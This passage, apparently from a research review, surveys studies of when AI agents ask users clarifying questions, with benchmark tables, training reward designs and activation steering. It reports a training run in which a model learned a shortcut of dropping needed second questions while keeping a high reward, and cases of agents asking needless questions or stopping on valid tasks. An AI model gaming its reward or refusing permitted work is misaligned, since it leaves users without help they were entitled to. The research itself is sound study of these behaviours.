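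The two studies suggest different times to check. On the iPhone, asking before the first action raised Sonnet's recall to 85.0%. On the web tasks, an agent that wrote its checks at the first step stopped in the right place only about a third of the time. The results probably differ because the tasks were missing different kinds of information. An agent can tell from "book a table for tomorrow" that it needs a time, but it has to see the prices to know that three drinks cost the same.

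Morae scored only about two points higher than Operator overall (55.2% against 53.1%), and it did worse on tasks that needed no pause. About 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. Morae ran on GPT-4o, so a newer model would presumably score higher and make fewer of these mistakes.

Ten other blind and low-vision participants then used all three agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks.

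| | Original web agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average time per task | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

All ten participants preferred Morae. Compared with Operator, it took about 43 seconds longer per task and completed 1.6 more tasks out of nine, or about four extra minutes for each additional task completed. One participant said they would be comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but that others might want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this.

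Some of Morae's extra successes may come from features other than its questions. It played sounds when it clicked or typed, confirmed results and worked with the participant's own screen reader, whereas Operator showed a remote browser as a stream of images. Still, the participants were real people who could judge their own choices, and the benefit Peng and colleagues found is consistent with the tests with simulated users.

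### References or preferences?

Most of this evidence concerns missing details and preferences. On the simulated iPhone, the details the agent can get only by asking are mainly ones such as travel dates, party sizes and acceptable substitutes. The agent can infer what most references such as "my usual restaurant" mean.

A few tasks do require a question about a reference. In one, the user says "a friend covered both our tickets" and wants to pay that friend back for their own share. The agent has to ask who the friend is, which resolves the reference, and how much to send, which fills in a missing detail. Both questions count equally towards asking recall.

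MobileWorld has clearer examples of unresolved references. In one task, "Kevin" refers to a particular person whose address the agent can't find. In another, the user wants the driving distance to Tianjin from "my hometown", and an agent enters Shanghai without asking where the user grew up. AmbiBench is harder to classify. The simulated user who wants "a hamburger meal" has a Filet-O-Fish in mind, but a real person using those words might be happy with any burger and might not expect fish.

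The sparkling water example concerns a preference. A user who asks for the cheapest one doesn't have a particular bottle in mind, so there is a choice to make but no referent to recover. Many of the 75 requests with several matching options seem to be like this, though Peng and colleagues also mention several calendar entries labelled "Tuesday", where the user may well mean a specific one.

Common tests may also contain fewer references like "this number" than real instructions do. *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on instructions from older adults, classified 12.85% of those instructions as referentially ambiguous, compared with none in the existing tests it examined. Examples include "Add this number to the blacklist" and "Screenshot this page". An agent that can see the screen could often resolve these without asking, so the share that needs a clarification question is probably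 lower.

Questions could help more with references than with preferences. If the agent has found both staging servers, the user usually knows which one they meant and can answer with a single tap. But the agent has to find both first, so questions asked at the start would often come too early. None of these studies reports a separate success rate for tasks where the agent asked what an expression referred to, so the size of that benefit for GUI agents is still unknown.

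## Do clarification questions reduce errors in tool-using and coding agents?

Tool-using and coding agents also do much better when they get the missing information from the user, but they usually ask for only part of it. AppWorld-UL (July 2026) gives unusually clear evidence of this because its designers know exactly what each agent has to find out.

Chen and colleagues started with tasks that an agent could complete alone in nine simulated everyday apps. They then removed a fact from the instruction or changed the contents of an account so that the agent needed the user's help. They gave the missing fact only to the simulated user, as a question and answer. Each alteration took about six hours to design, build and check. They produced 516 tasks, of which 306 require one kind of help and 210 require two or three.

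In the task mentioned earlier, the user wants to email a workout note, and the account contains two. If the agent asks which one to attach, the simulated user picks the one about motivation. If the agent asks about something outside the stored list, the simulated user tells it to work that out itself. An automatic test then checks what the agent attached and who received the email.

An agent that attaches the motivation note without asking passes this test by luck, so Chen and colleagues' main score also requires the agent to have asked every stored question. They ran GPT-5.5 as a *code agent*, which operates the apps by writing short programs, under three conditions: with a simulated user who refused to reveal anything, in the normal setting, and with all the answers provided from the start. The table also gives Claude Opus 4.7's results in the normal setting.

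| Type of task | GPT-5.5, information withheld | GPT-5.5, normal | GPT-5.5, information supplied | Claude Opus 4.7, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible as stated | 8.8% | 61.8% | 80.4% | 61.8% |
| Underspecified | 24.5% | 38.2% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Needs confirmation | 22.6% | 58.8% | 76.5% | 60.8% |
| Two or three of these | 4.3% | 25.7% | 75.2% | 35.7% |
| All tasks | 12.8% | 41.8% | 78.1% | 48.6% |

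The two "normal" columns use the stricter score, while the other two count any run that passed the automatic test. GPT-5.5 must therefore have passed the automatic test in at least 41.8% of runs in the normal setting, so being able to ask raised its pass rate by at least 29 percentage points.

Underspecified tasks most resemble references with several matches, though some instead lack a detail, such as the date of a trip. GPT-5.5 completed about a quarter of them with no help, presumably because a guess between two matching notes is right half the time.

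Each underspecified task has one stored question, so asking recall is also the share of tasks in which the agent asked it. GPT-5.5 asked it in 51.0% of these tasks and completed 38.2%, so it succeeded in about 75% of the tasks where it asked. Opus succeeded in about 81%. Both rates are close to the 83.3% that GPT-5.5 achieved with the information supplied. Most of the drop in GPT-5.5's completion rate therefore seems to come from not asking, although the tasks where it noticed the problem may also have been easier.

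The low recall is surprising because the agents' prompt covers this situation almost exactly. The instruction is to always ask when there are several ways to do a task and no way to tell which is right, and the example given is a shop that sells several pairs of Nike shoes. GPT-5.5 asked much more often when a task was impossible as stated (80.4% recall). This fits the AgentAbstain results, where agents missed unclear requests more often than broken tools.

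### How much of the link is built in

Chen and colleagues report that the code agents' asking recall was 100% on successful tasks and only 37–40% on failed ones. Much of this link comes from the study's design, so it is weaker evidence for asking than it appears. Under the stricter score, a run with less than 100% recall can't count as a success. Under the ordinary score, recall and success are still linked because the researchers altered the tasks so that the agent would need the answers. A confusing task could also cause an agent both to miss the question and to make other mistakes.

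The comparison between withheld and supplied information is better evidence, because it keeps the agent and tasks the same and changes only the information. But like the clarified OSWorld instructions, it shows how much the information helps, not how much of it an agent would get by asking.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tie recall to success even more tightly. Their 300 tasks involve fixing software or writing database queries, and each has three to five gaps. They kept only tasks that agents almost always failed without help, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Some gaps are references with several possible matches. For example, one request mentions a "dominance rating", which could mean any of several numeric columns in the database.

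The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, information supplied | Queries, may ask | Queries, asking recall | Software, information supplied | Software, may ask | Software, asking recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
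| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The scores fall so far partly because the chance of missing at least one gap grows with the number of gaps. If an agent has a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps, and the chances are independent, it will ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. If the chance for each gap is 61%, that rises to about 14%. The loss will probably be much smaller than the table suggests when a user leaves only one reference unclear.

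### Adding an ask action

A more direct way to measure the benefit of asking is to run the same tasks with and without an ask action and score both the same way. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this with 100 altered versions of tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, deleting one or two pieces of information from each instruction. Their scores count a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded.

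| Model | One piece deleted, can't ask | One piece deleted, can ask | Two pieces deleted, can't ask | Two pieces deleted, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

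Every model improved, by 11 to 42 points. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Pu and colleagues chose many versions because agents had failed them in earlier trials, and agents sometimes pass on a later run by chance. With so few tasks, small differences between models also mean little.

In a smaller test with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues compared deleting a phrase with replacing it with a vague one, such as "the file". Vague references could be particularly hard because they often led the agent to a confident wrong assumption, whereas it sometimes noticed when a phrase was missing. The tasks in the table all use deletion, so they may underestimate how often an agent would miss an unclear reference.

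### Coding agents

Coding agents can often find missing details in the code. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether asking questions still helps. They had GPT-4o write vague summaries of 500 real software problems that users had reported on GitHub. Six models then worked on the problems with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report.

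All six models fixed significantly more problems when they could question the user than when they had only a summary of the report, with relative gains of up to 74%. When it could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of theirs, DeepSeek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

These figures measure how well the models use answers, because the prompt told them that the user had hidden details and required them to ask. The simulated user could also tell them which files to change, information that the full report didn't include. On the other hand, the problems are public and models may remember some of the solutions, which would raise their scores on the summaries and make questions look less useful. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps correctly from its own knowledge without exploring much of the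 code.

The stronger models needed different numbers of questions to get similar amounts of information. The two Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there, averaging about four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, usually straight away, and some of the answers were in the code. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again.

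Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether models ask questions when asking is optional. They gave each model either the full report or only the summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed questions about anything unclear, the moderate one told the model to check carefully for missing details, and the strong one stressed that success depended on asking. Each cell shows how often the model asked with only the summary, followed by how often it asked with the full report.

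| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Sonnet 4 better at distinguishing tasks with missing information from complete ones. It made Llama ask almost every time, whether or not anything was missing, and it made DeepSeek ask less. Qwen never asked. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

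The test was also fairly easy, because the summaries were much vaguer than the full reports. Real instructions are often detailed but leave one thing unclear. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so a model that explored longer before asking would look worse than it was.

### Newer coding models

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on vague versions of problems from the same set. Their system separated detecting missing information from writing code. It solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent, and asked few questions about the simple ones. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 can recognise missing information better than its usual behaviour shows.

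*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with models from autumn 2026. Its 100 tasks are based on paid jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, inspects the supplied files, questions a simulated client and then writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test to succeed. The researchers ran two of the cheaper models under four conditions.

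| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before coding | Questions at any time | Complete requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking before coding raised Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points (95% CI 33 to 53) and Flash's by 34 (95% CI 25 to 43). Questions closed 62% of the gap between no information and full information for Luna, and 52% for Flash. All four conditions use the same score, so this comparison is cleaner than the one in AppWorld-UL.

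Part of this gain comes from the agent learning how the software must start and what data format it must accept and return to pass the acceptance tests. An agent that can't learn these details may fail even if it understands the business perfectly. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to ask about them, so the gain also depends on that instruction.

Stronger models still left many questions unasked. The best of the nine that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks. When the agents stopped asking questions, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. Agents rarely got a requirement wrong once the client had explained it. In a separate quiz, their answers were incorrect for about 3–6% of the explained requirements and incomplete for about 2–15%.

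Most surprisingly, agents that could keep asking while they coded (the "questions at any time" column) did much worse than those that had to finish asking first. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers as they revised the code. These agents also did worse on the quiz, which fits that explanation.

Results from HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar support having an agent explore its environment first, then ask, and only then build. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. The agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the client's files before they asked. An agent may still need to ask later if it runs into something it couldn't have foreseen, but it then has to check which of its earlier decisions the answer changes.

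### References to things the user can see

The tests so far use written requests about files, records and code. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests references to things in front of the user. An agent watches a 10- to 30-second video filmed from the user's point of view, sometimes with smart glasses, and then uses tools to carry out a request. In one task, the user wants something added to the shopping cart if "this wine" costs more than $100. The agent has to identify the bottle in the video before it can look up the price.

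Across 1,590 tasks, the best of eight models succeeded 41.6% of the time in a static mode, 36.2% in an ordinary conversation and 27.0% in a harder one. In some tasks, the simulated user holds back a necessary detail until the agent asks. The scores depend on object recognition, reasoning, tool use and conversation together, so they don't measure how often a question would have fixed a wrong reference.

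To keep the simulated user on task, Liu and colleagues have a second model check each reply before the agent receives it, partly to make sure that the simulated user resists misleading suggestions. This makes the test more consistent, but real people are easier to mislead. For example, if an agent asks "You mean the Merlot, right?", a distracted shopper may say yes even if they wanted a different bottle.

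### Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

In every experiment above, a language model plays the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how much that matters in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. They recruited 451 people online to play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users that dealt with the same agent.

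The simulated users were more cooperative than the real users, and their writing varied less. They tended to give all their information at the start and showed little genuine uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while real users were more likely to push back. Overall, agents succeeded more often with simulated users, who also rated them more favourably.

Zhou and colleagues combined their measures into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating a user.

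The effect on success rates was smaller for some models. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with different groups of people differed by an average of 8.1 percentage points. When GPT-4o played the user, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points, even though GPT-4o's writing style was very unlike theirs. This is mildly reassuring about the results of Ambig-SWE, which also used GPT-4o as the user. The difference was 17.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 22.0 for a model trained specifically to sound human.

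AppWorld-UL's simulated user, by contrast, reveals a stored answer only when the agent asks a matching question, so it can't give everything away at the start. In some ways it may be less helpful than a person, since someone asked a vague question about their workout notes might guess what the agent needs and tell it.

Chen and colleagues read 312 of the simulated user's replies and judged four of them (1.3%) wrong. They also tested GPT-5.5 as the agent with different models playing the user. It scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. The choice of user model therefore doesn't change the main finding, but the 5.3-point spread is larger than the gap between some agents. GLM 5.1, for instance, scored 38.9%, which is 2.9 points below GPT-5.5's 41.8%.

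Neither check shows how a real user would behave. The reviewers judged whether a person who knew the stored answers would reply in a similar way, but a real user might not remember which note is which, or might say "the recent one" and cause a new ambiguity. All three user models also come from OpenAI and worked from the same stored answers, so their similar results aren't surprising.

Simulated users make more mistakes when they have to answer from a long document. In SWE-Clar, a second model acted as reviewer and sent back 561 of the simulated client's 4,418 replies. About 300 of those were wrong, or 7% of all replies, and the review corrected most of them. Real clients have no such reviewer, and wrong answers can do a lot of damage, as they did with Kwon and colleagues' robot.

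Real clients may also not yet know what they want when the agent asks. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers that Li and colleagues studied, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. If a client changed their mind, the researchers kept only the final version. The simulated client could therefore give a settled answer on the first day, when the real client might still have changed their mind.

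None of these studies compares asking with not asking for real users of tool-using or coding agents. Zhou and colleagues recruited real people but gave them written goals, and tested a standard customer service agent without varying whether it could ask questions. The closest trial with real users is the small one of Morae, a GUI agent. Real users may react to questions in ways that an automatic test wouldn't detect. For example, they may check the result less carefully, as in Zheng and colleagues' study.

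## Can models be taught to ask at the right time?

Training can teach a model to ask about unclear requests without asking about everything, but most of the evidence comes from question answering. Ordinary training tends to discourage models from asking when a request is unclear.

Agents learn partly through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in the high-scoring ones. Suppose a task is "restart staging-eu" and a successful restart scores 1. An attempt that first asks which server to restart can score no higher than one that restarts it immediately, and it scores 0 if it runs out of steps. If every task is fully specified like this one, asking never raises the score, so training doesn't encourage it. Training on such tasks can also make it harder to teach the model to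 ask later, because a model that never asks produces no questions for a new reward to reinforce.

Human ratings may have a similar effect, because raters usually compare only the next message in a conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that raters prefer an answer that looks complete over a clarifying question, because they don't see the better answer the question would lead to. They therefore let the conversation continue before comparing the responses.

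Suppose four people ask the same question about "football", and two of them mean soccer. An immediate answer about soccer satisfies two of the four. If the model first asks which sport they mean, it can satisfy all four, so asking counts as the better response. If both approaches satisfy the same number of people, answering immediately counts as better. In the study, language models simulated the people, using answers that human annotators had recorded for real Google searches.

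Zhang and colleagues took three small models that always asked a question and trained them to choose better ones. Ranking questions by the final answers they led to raised the models' F1 score, which measures how well those answers matched the recorded ones, by 5 to 7 points. Ranking questions with an ordinary reward model, trained on ratings of single messages, changed the score by between −0.6 and +2.4 points. Both versions always asked, so the comparison shows that looking ahead to the final answer helps a model choose a question, but it doesn't test whether raters discourage questions in the first place.

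Another version could decide whether to ask for clarification. With Llama 2, its decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate.

### Rewarding the question and the decision to ask

CIGAsk, the training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (September 2026), rewards the two skills separately. It works as follows:

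1. The model makes five attempts at each query. In each attempt, it can ask up to three questions before it answers. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the query meant.
2. The final answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how much it overlaps with the correct one.
3. For each question, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it. The question earns 0.3 × ln(probability with the reply ÷ probability without it), with the logarithm limited to between −0.5 and 2.
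4. The attempt gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query. It loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns no bonus.

Suppose a document lists a company's losses for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the loss", meaning the one for 2019. The frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4. If the model asks "Which year?" and the user says 2019, the probability rises to 0.8, and the reward is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21. If the model asks "Can you give more context?", the reply might raise the probability only to 0.42, for a reward of about 0.01. The table adds up the rewards for several possible attempts.

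| Attempt | Final answer | Question | Decision to ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query: asks which year, answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | +0.3 | 1.51 |
| Ambiguous query: asks for context, answers wrongly | 0 | 0.01 | +0.3 | 0.31 |
| Ambiguous query: guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguous query: guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Clear query: answers correctly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
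| Clear query: asks needlessly, answers correctly | 1 | 0.01 | −0.3 | 0.71 |

A lucky guess gets a higher reward than a vague question followed by a wrong answer, but a specific question gets a much higher reward than either. The method then rescales these raw rewards relative to the other attempts at the same query, and gives the credit for a question only to the part of the attempt where the model asked it.

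The main test used 1,952 queries about financial tables and text, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Version | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
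| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for questions | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for the decision to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

The untrained model asked about clear queries more often than ambiguous ones when the prompt let it choose whether to ask. CIGAsk reversed this, mostly through its reward for the decision to ask. Its reward for questions mainly improved the answers that followed them.

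The trained model still asked for clarification too often. About 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 queries it would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous and 218 clear ones. The same method did much better with Google's Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, more than four-fifths of its questions would be about ambiguous queries.

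Freezing the scoring model seems to matter. When the model scored its own questions as it changed during training, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and it asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries. Deng and colleagues also used the model in training as the scorer and still got an improvement, so freezing may not always be necessary. Rewarding the change in probability was important in their experiments. When they rewarded only a high probability after the reply, the agent completed 10.0% of airline tasks, fewer than with no questions.

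CIGAsk's results come from question answering, not from agents. The model answered from a text, a table or its own knowledge, and its mistakes couldn't delete data the way an agent's can. The training also requires each query to be labeled as ambiguous or not, and developers rarely have such labels for real requests. Each result comes from a single training run.

Other researchers set the value of a question by hand. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that targets none of the missing information. It gains 0.8 for a question that targets some of that information and 1 for a question that targets all of it. A model that is still asking at the last turn loses 2 points, so it can't avoid a penalty by never answering. With rewards like these, developers need to include plenty of complete requests in training, or the model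 could learn to always ask a question first.

### Which details are worth asking about?

When a software request has several gaps, an agent also has to decide which ones to ask about. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the information missing from real bug reports into six kinds, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports, leaving out different kinds of information each time, and a coding agent tried to fix the bugs using 700 of the resulting versions. It succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

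To estimate the value of each kind of information, they used *Shapley values*, which average how much something contributes over every order in which it could be added. Suppose a fix has a 20% chance of success without the error message or advice on the solution, 40% with only the message, 30% with only the advice and 44% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 17 points. The same calculation gives the advice a value of 7 points.

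In the study, researchers used a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information present, then averaged the size of each kind's contribution. Error information contributed the most (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

Asking for valuable information still doesn't help if the user can't provide it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as "Share the stack trace," rather than the inner workings of the program, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" This is an imperfect test of what users know, since people often know things they didn't write down.

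They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions for the coding agent. Its reward is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer
- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user can answer
- the average value of the information they ask for, based on the Shapley values

A set of questions that scores badly on an early measure gets no credit for the later ones. Without this rule, the model could get a high score for answerability by asking for information the user had already given.

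| Questions written by | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the value score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, full report supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI closed three-quarters of the performance gap between the shortened and full reports. It led GPT-5 by only three of the 250 reports, so its main advantage was asking 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's.

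After training, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable by the researchers' definition, almost the same as for GPT-5. Every report in the test was incomplete, so the results don't show whether CLARITI would refrain from asking questions when a report was complete.

### Training on references

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains models to resolve ambiguous references in dialogue. Some conversations require one question before the model can identify the object, and others require two or three. A model trained to copy ideal decisions answered after the right number of questions in 89.1% of the two-question conversations and 66.7% of the three-question ones.

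Reinforcement learning sometimes taught models a bad shortcut. In one training run, after about 8,000 conversations, the model stopped asking second questions. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or three, but its average reward was still 0.881. Presumably, one question was usually enough. A developer who looked only at the average could easily miss the problem.

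The paper also describes a method that keeps an explicit set of candidate referents. More than 99% of the method's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate was left. That rule is easy to check, but it only works if the intended referent is in the set.

### Changing behaviour without retraining

Developers can also change what a model does while it is running. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictGUI, a test built from screenshots of phone apps. It has 2,364 normal instructions and 2,296 that an agent shouldn't carry out. About half of the instructions in the second group contradict themselves, such as "Tap the 'Delete' button in order to save the file". The rest don't match what is on the screen, such as an instruction to click a red app icon when the icon is blue.

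The ConflictGuard method has two components. The first is a paragraph in the prompt that tells the agent to check whether the instruction makes sense and matches the screen, and to end the task if it doesn't. The second is *activation steering*, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a request.

To prepare the steering, the researchers compared the model's internal state on 300 pairs of normal and conflicting instructions for each type of conflict, which gave them a direction that indicates a conflict. They found a second direction by comparing responses that end the task with responses that click. While the agent runs, the software measures how closely the model's internal state matches either type of conflict. If the match is close enough, the software adds a multiple of the second direction to that state, which pushes the model towards ending the task.

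The table gives averages for five open models.

| Setting | Stopped on conflicting instructions | Succeeded on normal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.9% | 75.8% |
| Prompt only | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Prompt and steering | 58.6% | 73.2% |

The steering has to be selective. Applying it to every instruction cut success on normal instructions from 70.8% to 46.2% for one model and from 76.8% to 29.2% for another.

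ConflictGuard does 2.6 percentage points worse on normal instructions, which are far more common in everyday use than conflicting ones. If one in 100 instructions contains a conflict, ConflictGuard would correctly stop about five more times per 1,000 instructions and fail on about 26 more normal ones. If missing a conflict and failing a normal instruction were equally bad, it would be worth using only when at least about one instruction in 20 contained a conflict. If carrying out a conflicting instruction could delete someone's files, it would be worth using even when conflicts were much rarer.

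Conflicts that emerge during a task are harder. On 50 longer tasks where the conflict appeared only after several steps, one model's success rate rose from 2% to 36%.

### Stopping and asking

ConflictGuard teaches an agent to stop, which is only part of what a user needs, because the user then has to start the task again. If the agent asks a question instead, it can continue once it has the answer. For example, a user who asks for the red icon when the icon is blue probably misremembered the colour, so "The icon is blue. Shall I open it?" would be more useful than ending the task.

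The test doesn't measure this difference. Huang and colleagues count a message to the user as a stop if it contains a phrase such as "cannot find" or "not visible". A model that explains the problem gets the same credit as one that just ends the task, and a helpful question without one of those phrases may get none.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone agent with two separate actions for involving the user. When an instruction has several readings, the agent uses "clarify" to ask for all the missing information in one question, then resumes the session after the user answers. Before a payment or deletion, it uses "call_user" to stop at the relevant screen and hand back control. The agent learns when to use each action from annotated examples. A model that has only learned to end the task would treat both situations as failures.

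### Prompts, training or better tools?

Prompts are the easiest remedy to apply, and they can be used on closed models that outsiders can't retrain or steer. With the ConflictGuard prompt alone, GPT-5 stopped on about half of the conflicting instructions, up from under 5%, and did just as well on normal ones. But the prompt barely changed how two of the GUI models behaved. Prompts can also make models ask many unnecessary questions, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in iPrefBench's clarification phase.

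More questions don't always help. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on booking tasks with a simulated user, some of whose sentences never reached the agent. Warning the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but its success rate changed by less than two percentage points. In a separate test, a single well-timed request to repeat the lost information recovered 41% of the loss (25% in the cases that passed a later check), while asking after every gap recovered only 12%. The agents had trouble working out which missing details mattered.

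Training can teach a model when to ask, but the model may learn habits that suit only the simulated user. CIGAsk training worked less well with a weak simulator. A 3-billion-parameter simulator gave a reply that matched the intended meaning for only one of eight ambiguous queries checked. A model trained with it asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87.3% when GPT-4o played the user.

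An overly helpful simulator could cause the opposite problem, but the evidence is less clear. Bao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with a simulated user who stated every detail. When they hid about 40% of the user's sentences, the agent's success rate fell by 12.7 points on shopping tasks and 10.9 on booking tasks. The untrained model lost 14.7 and 8.3 points, so much of the drop probably comes from the missing information. Training with a simulated user who left out details didn't reliably help.

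Training worked better when it gave credit to individual turns. The agent writes down what the task needs and what is missing, and training compares attempts that have reached the same point. On booking tasks where users left out information, this raised the larger model's success rate from 74.8% to 81.5%.

Developers can also vary the simulated user's patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with a user who answers every question and another with a user who may stop answering at an unknown point. This should give the second assistant a reason to ask its most valuable question first.

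Training may also fail to carry over to kinds of ambiguity it didn't include. A model that has learned to ask "Which year?" might not notice that "Anna" could refer to two people. Ellinger and Groh's training on "Why can it fly?" did carry over to other properties, and Deng and colleagues' clarifier, trained on retail tasks, also helped with airline ones. ConflictGuard, without further adjustment, raised one model's refusals on the missing-target instructions in VenusBench-GD from 19.2% to 73.2%. But these tests are all fairly close to the original training, and none measures whether a model trained on missing details also notices references with several matches.

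Changes to the surrounding software rely less on the model's judgement. Suppose a restart function accepts the name "staging" and restarts the first server that matches. A developer could make it restart neither server and return an error that lists staging-eu and staging-us. Some computer-use interfaces already reject ambiguous technical targets similarly. An error also gives the agent a clear sign that something is wrong, and models in the AgentAbstain tests handled broken tools better than unclear requests.

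After getting the error, the agent could still pick the first server on the list and try again, so the developer may also need a prompt or training that makes the agent ask the user. If the function returns an error for every partial match, the agent may ask about names that are clear in context. Like the interfaces that reject ambiguous targets, the function also can't catch a wrong choice if the agent sends the exact name of the wrong server.
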